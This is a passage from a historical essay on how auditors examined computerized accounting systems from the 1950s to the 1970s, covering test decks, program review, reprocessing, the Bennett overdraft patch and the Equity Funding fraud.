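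Many companies met these conditions without trying to help their auditors. Davis pointed out that they needed the trail themselves and tended to keep the methods they understood, even when their equipment could have worked more efficiently with other methods.

Touche Ross listed the method's advantages as low cost, little need for technical training, a focus on results, and objectives that everyone could understand. Davis considered it the most economical approach under proper conditions, and satisfactory in practice. Touche Ross also saw a disadvantage for the accounting firm, because staff who used only this method would learn nothing about computers and might be unprepared for more complex audits.

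Even in a suitable system, the auditor had to plan further ahead than with manual books. The company might keep some information only briefly or never print it, so the auditor had to ask for it in advance. In the receivables case, the list of balances by age did not show which accounts were in dispute or the type of customer. The master file contained both, but the auditor had to request a special listing well before sending the confirmation letters.

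Summarized output caused a more serious problem. If a labor report shows only a department's total wages, an auditor cannot find employee 318's $138.00 in it. To trace the amount in either direction, the auditor must then know how the program combined the individual records. Touche Ross warned that the auditor needed detailed output at every stage of an application, and that this output might not be available.

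Integrated systems removed the printouts between stages. One entry might update several files and trigger further transactions, as in the RAMAC systems that Price Waterhouse had studied. An auditor who found a wrong customer balance would have fewer places to look for the cause. Touche Ross added that companies were replacing manual approvals with rules in their programs. In the payroll example, the auditor could look for the foreman's approval on the time sheet. If the program approved the hours instead, the auditor would have no such evidence and would have to know what rule the program had applied.

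The method could also be impractical when a system handled many types of transactions. The AICPA's service-center guide describes an on-line system that kept the savings and loan accounts of about 30 associations. The auditors considered tracing a sample of transactions, but about 10% of the types made up about 90% of the volume, so they thought a sample that included all or most of the types would probably have to be very large.

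For example, if the system had 50 types, five would account for 90% of the transactions and the other 45 would share the remaining 10%. Each rare type would then average about 0.2% of the volume, the same share as the payroll error. If the 45 types were equally common, a random sample would need about 3,000 transactions for a 95% chance of including every one, and most of those transactions would repeat the same five types. Including a type once would also test only one of the ways the program might process it.

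The auditors could have used a computer program to pick out examples of each type, but writing its specifications would have taken nearly as much work as preparing a test deck. They chose the test deck because they expected to reuse it for several years.

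## Auditing through the computer: testing and reading the programs

The auditors of the savings and loan system gave up on tracing a sample of transactions because some types were too rare. With a test deck, they could make up those transactions themselves. A payroll clerk may never submit a card for 440 hours, but an auditor can punch one and see how the program handles it.

Auditors could run invented data through a program, process the client's real data themselves or read the code. With each method, they had to ask whether the program they examined was the one the client had used to keep its books. Auditors working around the computer could mostly ignore this question.

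### Building a test deck

Davis thought one test transaction of each type was enough, because a program processes every transaction of a given type the same way. Most of the work therefore goes into deciding what the types are.

The auditor starts with the program's documentation, the client's source documents, and the tests that the client's programmers used. Davis listed eleven general conditions to cover, including transactions out of sequence, missing data, letters where a number belongs, and amounts outside a limit. Reusing the programmers' tests saves time and shows how well they checked their own work, but an auditor who used only those tests would also miss whatever the programmers had overlooked.

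The test transactions also need master records to act on, and Davis described four ways to supply them:

- **The client's current records.** This tests the system under normal conditions, but someone must then reverse every test entry. The client may also blame the auditor for anything else that goes wrong in the run.
- **Fictitious records kept in the current file.** No real balances change, but the tests may still affect the company's reports, and the computer staff could use the fictitious records to commit fraud.
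- **Copies of current or obsolete records.** The auditor can test realistic data away from the live system, but has to arrange a separate run.
- **A separate file of simulated records.** The auditor can reuse the file, but it provides no evidence about the condition of the real one. One company used 24 simulated records to represent a file of 20,000 employees.

He recommended copies or a separate file to auditors without much experience.

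Suppose the auditor wants to test the payroll program from the earlier example, which should pay time and a half after 40 hours and reject any card for more than 80. The auditor sets up a separate file with five simulated employees, numbered 9001 to 9005, who each earn $3.00 an hour. There is no employee 9999. The table shows only gross pay, but the auditor would also work out the deductions.

| Test card | Expected result | What a different result would show |
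|---|---|---|
| Employee 9001, 40 hours | $120.00 | The program uses the wrong rate or multiplies incorrectly |
| Employee 9002, 44 hours | $138.00 | $132.00: no overtime premium. $198.00: the premium applies to all 44 hours |
| Employee 9003, 80 hours | $300.00 | $270.00: the premium stops after 60 hours. Rejection: the limit is too low |
| Employee 9004, 81 hours | Rejected and listed as an error | $304.50: the limit is missing or too high |
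| Employee 9005, 440 hours | Rejected and listed as an error | $1,920.00: there is no limit. $120.00: the program dropped the first digit and read 40 hours |
| Employee 9999, 40 hours | Rejected and listed as an error | A paycheck: the program pays people who are not on file. No entry anywhere: it loses the card |

The six cards total 725 hours. The program should accept 164 hours and reject 561, so the deck also tests the program's control totals.

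The 80-hour card would expose the mistaken return to the ordinary rate after 60 hours, which an auditor could not find by tracing employees who worked 44 hours, however many were traced. An auditor who tests the highest number of hours the program should accept would find this fault even without suspecting it. A test deck could also reveal the social security error with one simulated employee who crosses the tax limit that week, while finding it by random selection might take about 1,500 paychecks.

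A test deck provides no evidence about the real time sheets, so a payroll program could pass the test and still pay an employee who does not exist. Davis therefore wanted auditors to examine source documents as well. He called the method's applicability "severely restricted" and thought it most suitable where the program contained much of the control, the audit trail had gaps, or the volume of records made manual tests expensive.

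### Why a test deck cannot cover everything

Suppose a payroll program distinguishes twelve independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an employee is hourly, worked overtime, took vacation or has reached the tax limit. These can occur in 2^12, or 4,096, combinations. An auditor who took five minutes to work out the correct pay for each combination by hand would need about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Ten more conditions would raise the total to about 4.2 million combinations.

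An auditor could instead test one ordinary employee and then change one condition at a time, which takes 13 tests. Changing every pair of conditions would take another 66. But all 79 tests would miss a fault that occurs only when three particular conditions change together.

The auditor can often skip combinations that make no difference. Davis's example was a card that changed an employee's rate of pay. The program checked whether the new rate was over $10, whether the old rate on the card matched the file, whether the new rate differed from the old one, whether the name matched, and whether the date was valid. These five conditions have 32 combinations, but Davis needed only six test cards, one with everything right and one for each way to fail. If the new rate was over $10, for example, the program rejected the card without checking anything else, so it made no difference whether the name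 was also wrong.

That saving depends on the program working as its documentation describes. If a programmer had let one department exceed the $10 limit, all six tests could still pass, because the auditor would not know that the department mattered.

In its staff manual, Touche Ross made a similar objection to test data. Auditors base their tests on the documented controls, but "what will go wrong is what is not expected." The firm described software that could fill in test transactions with random values. This saved time and made it easier to include exceptional cases, but someone would still have to know the correct result for each transaction.

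With a test deck, the auditor can choose the inputs rather than wait for the client's employees to supply them. This is a great advantage, but a test deck is still a black-box test, and the phrase "through the computer" made it sound closer to reading the code than it was.

### A test at a factory with 11,600 employees

Davis included a case study of auditors who tested the labor and payroll system of a large manufacturer. The plant's 11,600 employees inserted plastic badges and punched job cards into recording devices on the shop floor, which had replaced timekeepers and handwritten time cards. The data then went into the payroll and cost records. Within an hour of the start of a shift, the computer printed a report for each foreman on absences, late arrivals and other exceptions.

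The auditors put simulated employees into the company's current master file and made badges for them. They went to two shops during the day and night shifts and used the badges in the recording devices. Their 42 transactions simulated cases such as an employee arriving within the three-minute grace period, one starting a job without clocking in, and a night-shift worker clocking in during the day. The data processing supervisors knew there would be a test, but not which transactions it would include. The foremen learned of it only after questioning the strange entries on their reports, so the auditors were also testing whether anyone read the reports.

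The system handled all but two of the test transactions as expected. The auditors returned on another day to find out why.

One problem was outside the program. The company had changed the format of its "leave early" cards but left some old ones in a rack in the shop, and the computer rejected them. An auditor who had only read the program would have found nothing wrong, because the program correctly rejected cards in the old format.

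The other problem was a programming error. The program failed to process the last employee on the file if the second-to-last had an exception. This could affect only one of the 11,600 employees at a time. The auditors' 42 test transactions revealed it only because the simulated employees happened to be at the end of the file and the second-to-last one had an exception. Davis acknowledged that a test would not necessarily find such an error.

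For the payroll programs, the auditors prepared another 196 transactions, some taken from the company's own tests. They included an employee hired and terminated on the same day, a former employee asking for a wage advance, and an employee who had already reached the social security limit. That last test would not have found the error in the invented payroll, because the error occurs only in the week when an employee crosses the limit.

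The auditors were satisfied with the payroll results. They suggested additional checks on incoming data and found that parts of the documentation and the company's own test data were out of date. They also traced real payroll records to documents that supported the pay rates and deductions.

### Processing the client's real data again

In controlled processing, the auditor takes charge of the run that produces a figure for the financial statements. Davis gave the example of an insurance company's monthly calculation of unearned premiums, the part of customers' premiums that paid for future coverage. The computer did the calculation for each policy but printed only the total, so the auditors had no detail to trace. They tested the program with invented data and had the company make them a copy. At the end of the year, the company used that copy to calculate the balance sheet figure under the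 auditors' supervision, so they knew which program had produced it, whatever the company had used in other months.

In reprocessing, the auditor reruns transactions that the company has already processed. For the payroll, the steps would be:

1. Obtain a copy of the program, then test it or review its code.
2. Choose a week from the year under audit and copy that week's transactions and the master file as it stood before the run, before the company reuses the tapes.
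3. Run the data through the auditor's copy.
4. Compare the 500 results with the paychecks the company issued, and investigate any differences.

If all 500 agree, the company's program gave the same result as the auditor's copy for every employee that week. The pay could still be wrong, because both programs could contain the same mistake. The auditor therefore has to check the copy first.

Davis thought reprocessing was, in principle, a very effective way to check whether a company had processed its data as it claimed. But it took planning, computer time and considerable expertise, so outside auditors often preferred other methods.

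Auditors later developed two related methods, which Touche Ross described in 1973. In an integrated test facility, the auditor adds a fictitious unit, such as a division or an employee, to the client's live files and sends test transactions for it through normal processing. In parallel simulation, the auditor prepares a separate program that does the same job as the client's, runs the client's real data through it, and compares the results.

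The factory auditors had in effect used an integrated test facility several years earlier, when they added simulated employees to the live file.

### Reading the program

An auditor who reads a program can see how it would handle transactions that nobody has submitted yet. Michael Sobol, a certified information systems auditor, explained how to do this in a chapter of *A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing* (Hannan, 1982).

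The auditor first learns what the system is for and chooses a program worth reading. Sobol preferred programs that handled critical data and ran daily or weekly, and saw little sense in reading one the company was about to replace. The auditor then finds out who wrote the program and when, and which files it reads and writes. A cross-reference list, which the computer can print with the code, shows every line that mentions an item, such as overtime pay. The auditor can use the list to follow that item through the program, or read the whole program line by line and compare it with the specification.

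In Sobol's example, the specification required the program to accept only two codes for an employee's sex, 1 for male and 2 for female. The programmer wrote an instruction that sent code 1 to the routine for men and let everything else continue to the routine for women. If a keypunch operator typed a 7, the program would process the employee as a woman and report no error.

A test deck would also find this fault, but only if the auditor thought to include an invalid code. Someone reading the instruction could see what happens to every code. Reading the program would just as easily reveal an overtime premium that stopped at 60 hours.

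Many auditors found flowcharts easier to follow than code. By 1973, most computers could run software that drew flowcharts automatically from a program. Touche Ross thought these charts useful for examining specific logic, but the software was often expensive, and an auditor unfamiliar with the application could still spend a long time on them.

Touche Ross called reading the program listing the least used of the methods in its manual. Reading required a high level of expertise in the programming language and was slow for large applications. A listing became obsolete as soon as someone changed the program, and it did not include the operating system and other software that ran with the program. The firm thought reading was best for examining a specific problem.

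Sobol agreed that reading a program took time and skilled staff, but pointed out that preparing enough test cases to check every control could take longer. Both views are reasonable. A short program with many interacting conditions may be quicker to read than to test, while a very long one that handles only a few types of transactions may be quicker to test.

He also described mapping, which combines the two. A software package records which instructions the computer carries out as the program runs. If an auditor runs a test deck and some instructions never execute, either the deck is incomplete or the program contains something that the documentation left out. The auditor can then read those few instructions instead of the whole program.

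Reading the code, which auditors came to call program review, gained some acceptance after 1973. Sobol cites a 1979 AICPA publication, *Computer Assisted Audit Techniques*, that discussed its usefulness. Earl (1980) wrote in *Program Review* that it was becoming an accepted technique. He proposed a procedure, analyzed the experience of people who had used it, and asked whether program review had a legitimate place in both internal and external audits. He suggested that internal auditors in particular might value it and were relatively well placed to use it.

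Blank had said much the same in 1956 about computer controls in general, and Earl's conclusion is plausible. But outside auditors probably did not use the technique routinely in the years before 1980, since it was only "becoming" accepted then and someone still needed to ask whether it was legitimate.

### The problem of the program

An auditor who tests or reads a program, however thoroughly, learns nothing about the company's records if the company used a different program to produce them. Davis called this "the problem of the program." The problem is worst for the test deck, because it tests a program at only one moment, whereas an auditor who traces transactions can sample them from the whole year.

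The auditor first has to know that the program being tested is the one currently in use. Davis suggested asking, without warning, for the program from the librarian who looked after the company's tapes. The auditor could also wait for a regular run to finish and have the operator leave the program in the computer for the test. This gave better assurance where programmers often changed the program, because the auditor tested the version that had just processed real data.

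The factory auditors requested program tapes without warning and compared their serial numbers with the library's records of where each program had been and who had used it. These records had some value as evidence because the company kept the library physically and organizationally separate from the programmers. A programmer with a key to the library could have replaced a tape and changed the records to match.

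Next, the auditor has to know that the company used the same program for the rest of the year. Davis gave three ways to check:

- Have the tested program process the data under the auditor's control, or use it to reprocess a sample from earlier in the year.
- Repeat the test deck at intervals, which outside auditors could seldom do.
- Rely on the company's controls over program changes, after testing that they worked.

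The last was probably the most practical for many outside auditors, but it brought them back to examining people and paperwork. An auditor who tested a program in December might have to infer what it did in March from signed change forms and a librarian's journal. Davis wanted some independent evidence that those controls had worked, such as surprise tests by the company's internal auditors.

Reading the code could also mislead an auditor. Programmers wrote instructions in a language people could read, called source code, and the computer translated them into machine language, called object code. Only the object code ran. Someone who knew how could change it directly with a "patch" and leave the source code as it was. The auditor could then find nothing wrong in the source code even though the company was running a different program.

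Davis recommended that an auditor who wanted to use one of the client's programs obtain the source deck and have it translated again, which would exclude any patches made only to the object code. This protects the auditor's copy but does not prove that the company ran the same program. To check this, the auditor could compare the new object code with the company's, if the same translation software had produced both, or reprocess past data and compare the results.

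Controlled processing avoids most of these difficulties for the figure it produces. For everything else, the auditor must either compare the programs examined with those the company actually ran or place some trust in the people who looked after them.

### Which method would have exposed the overdraft fraud

Davis's account of an unnamed programmer who made a bank's program skip his own overdrafts matches the case of Milo Arthur Bennett. Bennett's firm did computer work for the National City Bank of Minneapolis, according to a *Time* article quoted by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a computer security organization. *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, adds that his overdrafts had reached $1,357 by September 1966, when the computer failed. He confessed to the FBI, reportedly repaid the money, and received a suspended sentence. His prosecution in January 1967 was reportedly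 the first federal case over the criminal use of a computer.

Davis says the programmer inserted the patch while operating the computer. This suggests that he changed only the object code, though he had also written the program and could have changed the source code too.

| Method | Would it have exposed him? |
|---|---|
| Tracing from the overdraft report to the accounts | No. Every overdraft on the report was real |
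| Tracing from the accounts to the report | Yes, if the sample included his account while it was overdrawn |
| Test deck with simulated accounts | No. The program reported everyone's overdrafts except his |
| Test deck with copies of real accounts | Yes, if the auditor made his account overdrawn and tested the patched program |
| Integrated test facility | No. The fictitious account would have appeared on the report as it should |
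| Reprocessing past data | Yes, if he was overdrawn at the time, the auditor's copy lacked the patch, and the auditor compared the two reports |
| Parallel simulation | Yes, if he was overdrawn at the time and the auditor simulated this report |
| Reading the source code | Yes, if he had also changed the source code |
| Reading the object code | Yes, if the auditor had the patched version and could recognize the change |

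A larger test deck would not have helped. If the overdraft program had distinguished twelve conditions, an auditor could have tried all 4,096 combinations on simulated accounts and received a correct report every time. The patch added a thirteenth condition, whether the account belonged to Bennett, and none of the simulated accounts did. An auditor might have caught him by testing the accounts of people with access to the computer, but would have had to suspect that kind of fraud first.

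Reprocessing and parallel simulation do not require that suspicion, because the client's real data already includes the programmer's account. The bank's breakdown had the same effect as a parallel simulation, because the staff prepared the report by hand, without using the program.

Reading the code could have revealed the patch even before he overdrew his account. An instruction that singles out one account number is hard to justify and would probably stand out in source code, but in object code it would be a few numbers among thousands. *Criminals con the computer*, a 1974 newspaper article about the case, described a patch as very difficult to detect even for a trained specialist. Mapping might have narrowed the search if the auditor had the patched version and the software could monitor object code, because the instruction to skip an account would never have run in a test with simulated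 accounts.

It would be hard to justify reading programs line by line to find $1,357, which is not a material amount for a bank. A cheaper option was to use audit software, such as the Auditape system from Haskins & Sells, to list every negative balance on the bank's file. The auditor could then compare the list with the overdraft report.

An auditor could also have asked who ran the machine and learned that one of the programmers sometimes did. The auditor would then have known that a clean copy of the program from the library was poor evidence of what the computer had run, though the answer would not have exposed the patch.

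## The 1960s argument and the 1968 report that rejected both labels

By December 1963, accountants knew the phrases "around the computer" and "through the computer" well enough to use them without defining them. Porter and DiMario (1963) did so in *Utilizing the Computer in Auditing*, an article about Firth Sterling, a Pittsburgh steel company whose new computer they had helped to audit. W. Thomas Porter Jr. worked for Touche Ross and was writing a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University on the use of computers in auditing. He later published a textbook, *Auditing electronic systems* (1966), and joined the task force that wrote *Auditing & EDP* with Davis.

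People such as Toan, Blank and Davis made the best arguments for auditing around the computer, but they also recommended testing programs in some circumstances. The disagreement was therefore mainly about how often auditors needed to test programs.

### Whether the opinion depended on the program

The auditor's opinion concerned the financial statements, and Wacek had pointed out that direct checks of the balances did not involve the client's program.

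An auditor could have applied this reasoning to most of the money owed to Firth Sterling. Its customers owed about $2.5 million on more than 4,000 accounts, and about 5% of the accounts made up about 80% of the value. By writing to roughly 200 customers, the auditor could have checked about $2 million of the balance without knowing anything about the program.

But, as with Stringer's cash count, confirmation could miss a sale that never reached the books. The number of confirmation letters also depended on how good the client's controls were. Haskins & Sells' *Internal Control in Electronic Accounting Systems* (1965), a manual on reviewing computer systems, makes an auditor's reliance on controls depend on a study of them, and by then some of those controls were inside the program.

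### Controls that the auditor could not watch

Haskins & Sells pointed out that auditors had once watched clerks do the work but could not see it inside a computer. An auditor who wanted to follow it had to translate the program into plain language. Programmers tended to write for the machine and leave out the explanations. Companies might also stop printing things just for the record, because "computers need not print anything to do the processing."

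Haskins & Sells divided the client's documentation into the "audit trail", meaning the readable input and output, and "procedural documentation", meaning the instructions to the computer and the steps directly connected with them. An auditor who worked around the computer relied mostly on the audit trail, but the firm considered the program and its documentation the main new feature in a review of controls.

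Even so, the firm did not tell auditors to study the program every time. It said the main problem in planning a review was deciding how much to study the program, and it left that decision to the auditor's judgment in each case. It did not consider a missing control a weakness if other practices gave adequate protection, and it said some controls would cost more than any damage they could prevent.

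The strongest reason for examining the program itself was that auditors could not tell from printed output which controls it lacked. In *Auditing and EDP*, a talk to internal auditors in Kansas City, Petruzzelli (1966) described two mistakes that Haskins & Sells had recently found while reviewing clients' controls.

One client had a billing system that seemed to work well. When the reviewers examined the program that calculated the invoices, they noticed that its table of sales tax rates stopped at 3%. The client had been charging too little tax on every invoice to a state with a higher rate.

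An auditor could also have found this error without examining the program. If one invoice in 20 went to an affected state, a sample of 60 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one, and comparing its tax with the state's actual rate would have exposed the error. But finding the error in the program did not depend on which invoices the auditor chose, and it also showed at once how many states were affected.

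The other client had moved its customer accounts from ledger cards to magnetic tape. It had planned to run the old and new systems side by side for one state, but the project was late and the staff did not finish even that test. They converted the whole file anyway, without checking that the customers' balances added up to the total in the general ledger. The reviewers found a difference of a quarter of a million dollars. An auditor could have found it just by comparing the two totals, without looking at the program.

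A careful auditor working around the computer could therefore have found both mistakes, but would probably have missed Bennett's patch and the overtime premium that stopped at 60 hours.

### The cost of testing and the shortage of skill

Auditing around the computer was cheap, and many firms lacked the staff to do anything else. In *Computer Survey Results*, Shaw and Connelly (1966) analyzed responses to a questionnaire sent to 13,888 AICPA member firms in June 1965. Of the 3,492 firms that replied, about 35% had at least one client with a computer, but only about 6% employed anyone full-time to write programs. Nearly a quarter had staff or partners in computer training, but more than half of the firms that rated the available training were dissatisfied with it.

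These figures may overstate the average firm's skill, because firms with an interest in computers were probably more likely to reply. They are also a poor guide to the audits of large companies. The median firm in the survey had between two and three accountants, and only 43 firms had more than 35. Those large firms probably audited a disproportionate share of the companies with computers.

Touche Ross found the work expensive, even though it was a large firm. The Firth Sterling project took about 530 hours, for a fee of $10,500. The auditors designed test orders to send through the company's teletypewriter network. One was a valid order whose quantity they would change the next day. Others had the wrong price, an improper discount, or an order number too long for the space on the tape. To find out whether anyone reviewed unfilled orders, the auditors would send a valid order and destroy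 the shipping copy. They also wrote a program, ART-I, to search a day's open orders for bad discounts, inconsistent prices and late shipments.

Firth Sterling had switched to the computer only that July, and its manual covered only order entry. In general, only the programmer who had drawn a flowchart could fully understand it. The programmers were too busy to help much and kept changing the programs. Touche Ross had prepared the feasibility study for the conversion and met the company's staff during the planning, so auditors without that history might have found the work even harder.

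Porter and DiMario divided the 530 hours into 230 for evaluating controls and designing tests, and 300 for writing programs to analyze the customer accounts at year-end. More than half the time therefore went into auditing with the computer. An auditor who planned to work around the computer would also have needed some of the 230 hours, because that approach required evaluating controls too, so the $10,500 is a high estimate of the cost of testing a client's programs.

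They also expected most of this time to be needed only once, and savings in manual work to partly offset it. If the audit programs saved 100 hours a year, for example, the firm would recover the 300 hours in three years, provided the client did not change its files in the meantime.

### The forecast that the printed trail would disappear

Auditing around the computer could stay cheap only while companies kept printing their records. Sulcas found a 1958 warning that losing the visible audit trail was a danger to auditors. He also cites John and Nissen, who thought the central problem in auditing computer systems was that some or all of the traditional trail was missing. Price Waterhouse had already described a system in which the customer's invoice was the only paper the company needed to produce.

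The forecast had an economic basis. Every listing used paper and machine time, so a designer seeking efficiency would tend to drop any that the company did not need. Wayne Boutell's 1965 book, *Auditing with the Computer*, discussed this tension between efficient design and control, and how auditors could adapt.

Porter and DiMario thought Firth Sterling's system had already changed the audit trail enough to require different tests. Yet the company still printed a daily register of orders, a daily journal of sales and cash receipts, and a monthly list of customers' balances by age. It kept its customer tapes for only three days before writing over them, so an auditor who wanted to analyze a particular day's file had to arrange for a copy within that time.

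Davis and his colleagues answered the forecast in 1968. They judged that the change had been slow, because managers needed the audit trail themselves, and that writers had often exaggerated it. This was true even of advanced systems where employees could enter transactions directly into the computer. Companies usually kept source documents anyway. Where they did not, managers generally insisted that the computer record every entry and the device and person it came from. The company could then sort and print that record in place of the missing documents.

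This addressed the fear that the trail would disappear, but not the fear that auditors couldn't read it. Davis agreed that more of the trail would move inside the computer and that auditors would need special procedures to access it. Like Blank in 1956, he was also describing many systems that companies had only recently converted from older methods.

### What the Internal Revenue Service required

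American companies also had to satisfy the tax authorities. The notice that Davis reprinted was Revenue Procedure 64-12, which the Internal Revenue Service issued on February 24, 1964, under the part of the tax code that requires taxpayers to keep records. To meet its guidelines, a company with computerized accounts had to:

- write out its general ledger, with references to sources, for each tax reporting period, and write out any supporting ledgers periodically;
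- be able to identify and produce the invoices and vouchers behind its summary figures;
- be able to trace any transaction back to its source or forward to a final total;
- store its tapes, printouts and supporting documents for as long as the tax rules required;
- keep a description of the computerized part of its accounting system, including the procedures, the controls, and the dates of important changes.

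The IRS acknowledged that this might make a system more complex and costly, but thought the expense could be negligible compared with what a company might later spend if its system could not readily support its tax return.

The procedure did more to keep transactions traceable than to preserve paper records. It let companies reconstruct transactions instead of printing them, so an auditor working around the computer could expect to find ledgers and invoices but might have to ask for the listings that connected them.

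The required description of the system was more useful to auditors who wanted to test programs. It gave them a list of controls to test, and the dates of changes helped them judge whether the company had used the same program all year. Porter and DiMario had described the lack of such documentation at Firth Sterling two months earlier. But a description could be wrong, and a programmer who made an unauthorized change would be unlikely to record it.

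Davis also expected the tax authorities to look closely at materials that a company charged to maintenance, repairs and construction, but to have little interest in ordinary production supplies. Their requirements made the audit trail less likely to disappear, but did not guarantee that it would include everything an auditor of the financial statements might want.

### Auditape and the client's own files

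If the records survived on tape, an auditor could read them there. At first, firms wrote a separate program for each client. Petruzzelli described one for a company that kept the shareholder accounts of five mutual funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission required confirmation of every account with unissued shares, between 95,000 and 100,000 accounts in all. The computer printed the confirmation requests on cards, each already punched with a control number. When shareholders returned the cards, the auditors ran them against a control file on tape. The computer could then list the shareholders who disagreed with their balances, those whose mail had come back, and those who had not replied.

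For a manufacturer, the firm's program compared the standard cost of every repair part with its selling price. It picked out the parts with extremely high or low profits, whose costs were the most likely to be wrong. Petruzzelli cautioned that such programs suited specific clients and machines and should not be expected to work elsewhere.

Haskins & Sells' Auditape removed most of the programming. Porter (1969), in *Generalized Computer-Audit Programs*, considered it the best and most promising example of a general set of audit routines. It consisted mainly of routines already written in machine language. The auditor filled in specification sheets and prepared cards that controlled which routines ran on the client's file, and the computer operator followed an instruction sheet. The auditor needed no special knowledge of computers or programming languages and could use the same routines on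 many kinds of records.

Some firms had written one set of audit programs for clients in a single industry, especially stockbrokers, and copied each client's files into a standard format. But they needed a new conversion program for each client with a different computer. Auditape avoided these conversions, though it worked only on a limited group of compatible machines.

Auditape gave auditors a third option. They could examine the client's file without tracing printouts or testing the client's program. This weakened the claims that only programmers could audit a computer system and that auditors depended on whatever the client chose to print.

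Audit software could sometimes expose a fault in the program as well. In the earlier payroll example, the program charged too much social security tax in the week when an employee reached the $7,500 limit. Software that could multiply and compare figures would find all 52 errors in one run by calculating 4% of each employee's earnings for the year, up to the limit, and comparing the result with the tax on file. For an employee who had reached the limit, the tax should be $300.00, but the file might show $305.20.

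If nobody had ever submitted a card for 440 hours, the same software would not reveal that the program would accept one. To discover that, the auditor still needed a test deck or the code.

### The position of the 1968 task force

The AICPA president, Robert Trueblood, appointed a task force on auditing and EDP in March 1966. Davis chaired it, and the other members were Donald Adams, Kenneth Cadematori, Donald Marvin, John O'Donnell, Porter, Stringer and George Trentin. They drafted chapters individually and discussed them as a group. Almost 100 people in accounting practice and industry then reviewed or commented on the text.

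*Auditing & EDP* was unofficial. The AICPA published it, but the institute's Council had not considered it, and the preface states that the work did not establish auditing standards. The task force wanted to guide practicing auditors and provide "a starting point for building a consensus of expert opinion."

Davis wrote that the book avoided both "around" and "through" because the terms tended to mislead. He explained that "around" might suggest that an auditor could ignore the computer. Instead, he distinguished between auditing "without using the computer" and auditing "using the computer", and discussed tests of the client's system separately from tests of its records.

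The task force favored neither method and said auditors should choose between them for each test, based on how well each would work and what it would cost. Using the computer was generally not justified for simple systems and small files, but was more likely to be justified for advanced systems and large files. The task force also said auditors should be capable of both methods, though not everyone on an audit team needed the same expertise. Many firms had at least one specialist in computer audits.

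Davis argued that auditors had to review the client's controls whichever method they chose, because computers needed new controls and programs now contained many checks that had once depended on divided duties and human judgment. An auditor who treated the machine as a giant calculator would overlook both kinds of control.

Much of the evidence for this review was visible without a computer: cards notched to show that an operator had verified them, entries in the machine-room log, authorizations for program changes, and sheets on which a clerk had reconciled control totals.

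### What the task force left unsettled

The task force clearly rejected the view that an auditor could ignore the computer, as Toan, Blank and Price Waterhouse had all done in the 1950s. The harder question was when printouts gave enough evidence about a control inside a program. Davis offered conditions, such as detailed printouts and simple processing, rather than a rule. He thought auditors could usually trace transactions even in quite complicated systems, though other methods might be more satisfactory. Two competent auditors could read this advice and reach opposite decisions about the same client. The disagreement continued, with DiGiorgio later demanding that auditors test every significant decision rule, whichever method they used.

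The new terms were also flawed because they classified a test by the auditor's equipment, while the dispute was about what the auditor needed to know. A test deck and Auditape both used the computer, but the test deck tested the program and Auditape tested the records. An auditor who read a program listing used no computer, yet examined the program more directly than either method did. The task force reduced this confusion by covering tests of systems and tests of records in separate chapters, but no chapter of its book was about reading code.

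The task force therefore did more to rename the two methods than to resolve the dispute between them. More usefully, it had every auditor review the controls and then choose a method for each test, instead of one method for the whole audit. This made it harder to use auditing "around" the computer as an excuse for knowing nothing about the system.

Not everyone adopted the advice or the new vocabulary. EDP Analyzer (1977), a computer-industry publication, reported that internal auditors too often thought their responsibilities covered only paper records, and that they tended to "audit around" computer systems. Davis had hoped to discourage this neglect and had tried to retire the phrase. The AICPA had issued an official standard for outside auditors in 1974.

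## 1973 to 2001: how the dispute ended

The usual explanation is that the dispute ended because a fraud discredited auditing around the computer. In the spring of 1973, investors learned that Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles company that sold life insurance and mutual funds, had invented much of its business. Independent auditors had approved its accounts, most recently for 1971. Much of the publicity described the scandal as a computer fraud.

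Accountants who examined the fraud afterward concluded that the computer had played a much smaller part than the publicity suggested. The dates still seem to fit, because the AICPA issued its standard on computer systems in 1974.

### How Equity Funding used its computer

Equity Funding's main product combined mutual fund shares with life insurance. A customer might buy $1,000 of mutual fund shares, pledge them as security for a $400 loan, and spend the $400 on the first premium of a life insurance policy. The company recorded the loan as an asset and its commission on the sale as income.

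Beginning in about 1964, employees added loans that no customer owed, and matching commission income, to the general ledger. Grosman (1976), in *How to audit a known fraud*, reported that this took only one accounting entry a month or a quarter, and involved no computer through at least 1969. Grosman worked on the audit for Touche Ross, which became the company's auditor when the fraud came out.

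In 1969 the company also began to invent life insurance policies and sell the risk on them to other insurers through reinsurance. According to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), a false policy with a premium of $100 a year brought in about $80 in cash in its first year. After that, the company had to pay the premiums to the reinsurer itself, so it invented more policies to raise the money. By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books did not exist.

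All these policies needed supporting records, and employees used the computer to produce them. In 1972 they rebuilt the whole year's journals, policy files and general ledger so that the false entries would not all appear in one month. The committee thought clerks could have done this by hand, but only with enormous work. Grosman reported that employees added the false records off-line, outside the regular processing, and needed no unusual programming. People from outside the computer department did much of the work, because the company let them use the machine, its programs and its files. The committee called the result a "computer-assisted fraud."

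One use of the computer was to deceive the auditors directly. The 1972 audit required a list of all the loans that made up the ledger total, so employees had the computer repeat the genuine loans until the list reached that total. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number, which made the repetitions hard to notice. If an auditor picked a line from the list, the company could produce genuine documents for it.

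### What ordinary procedures could have found

In May 1973 the AICPA's board asked for a special committee to consider whether auditing standards should change because of the Equity Funding fraud. The committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. It did not think auditors needed to know computer audit techniques to find it, and it recommended no new standards for computer records.

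The committee would have expected auditors to prepare their own list of the loans, with names and full account numbers, and compare its total with the ledger. It would also have expected them to write to a sample of borrowers and check that the pledged shares existed. According to Grosman, the ledger showed about $108 million in loans when the company filed for bankruptcy, while the detailed computer file added up to only $43 million. His team had to do much more work to establish that the file was complete, but the $65 million gap would have given any auditor a reason to ask questions.

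The fraud was also so large that even a small random sample would very likely have included a false policy. If two-thirds of the policies were false, the chance that five chosen at random were all genuine would be (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%. But employees forged the evidence. They wrote applications and medical reports for the policies that the auditors selected. They addressed some loan confirmation letters to colleagues and friends, who replied as instructed. They also rented an office in Chicago, under a name close to that of a real bank, to confirm $24 million of nonexistent bonds. The auditors at first forgot to mail the request for that confirmation.

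Auditors did not usually write to policyholders, because an insurance policy is a promise to pay and a company would not normally exaggerate what it owed. Reinsurance created a reason to exaggerate, since each extra policy could now increase reported earnings. The committee suggested that the AICPA consider clarifying its life insurance guide on this point, which had nothing to do with computers.

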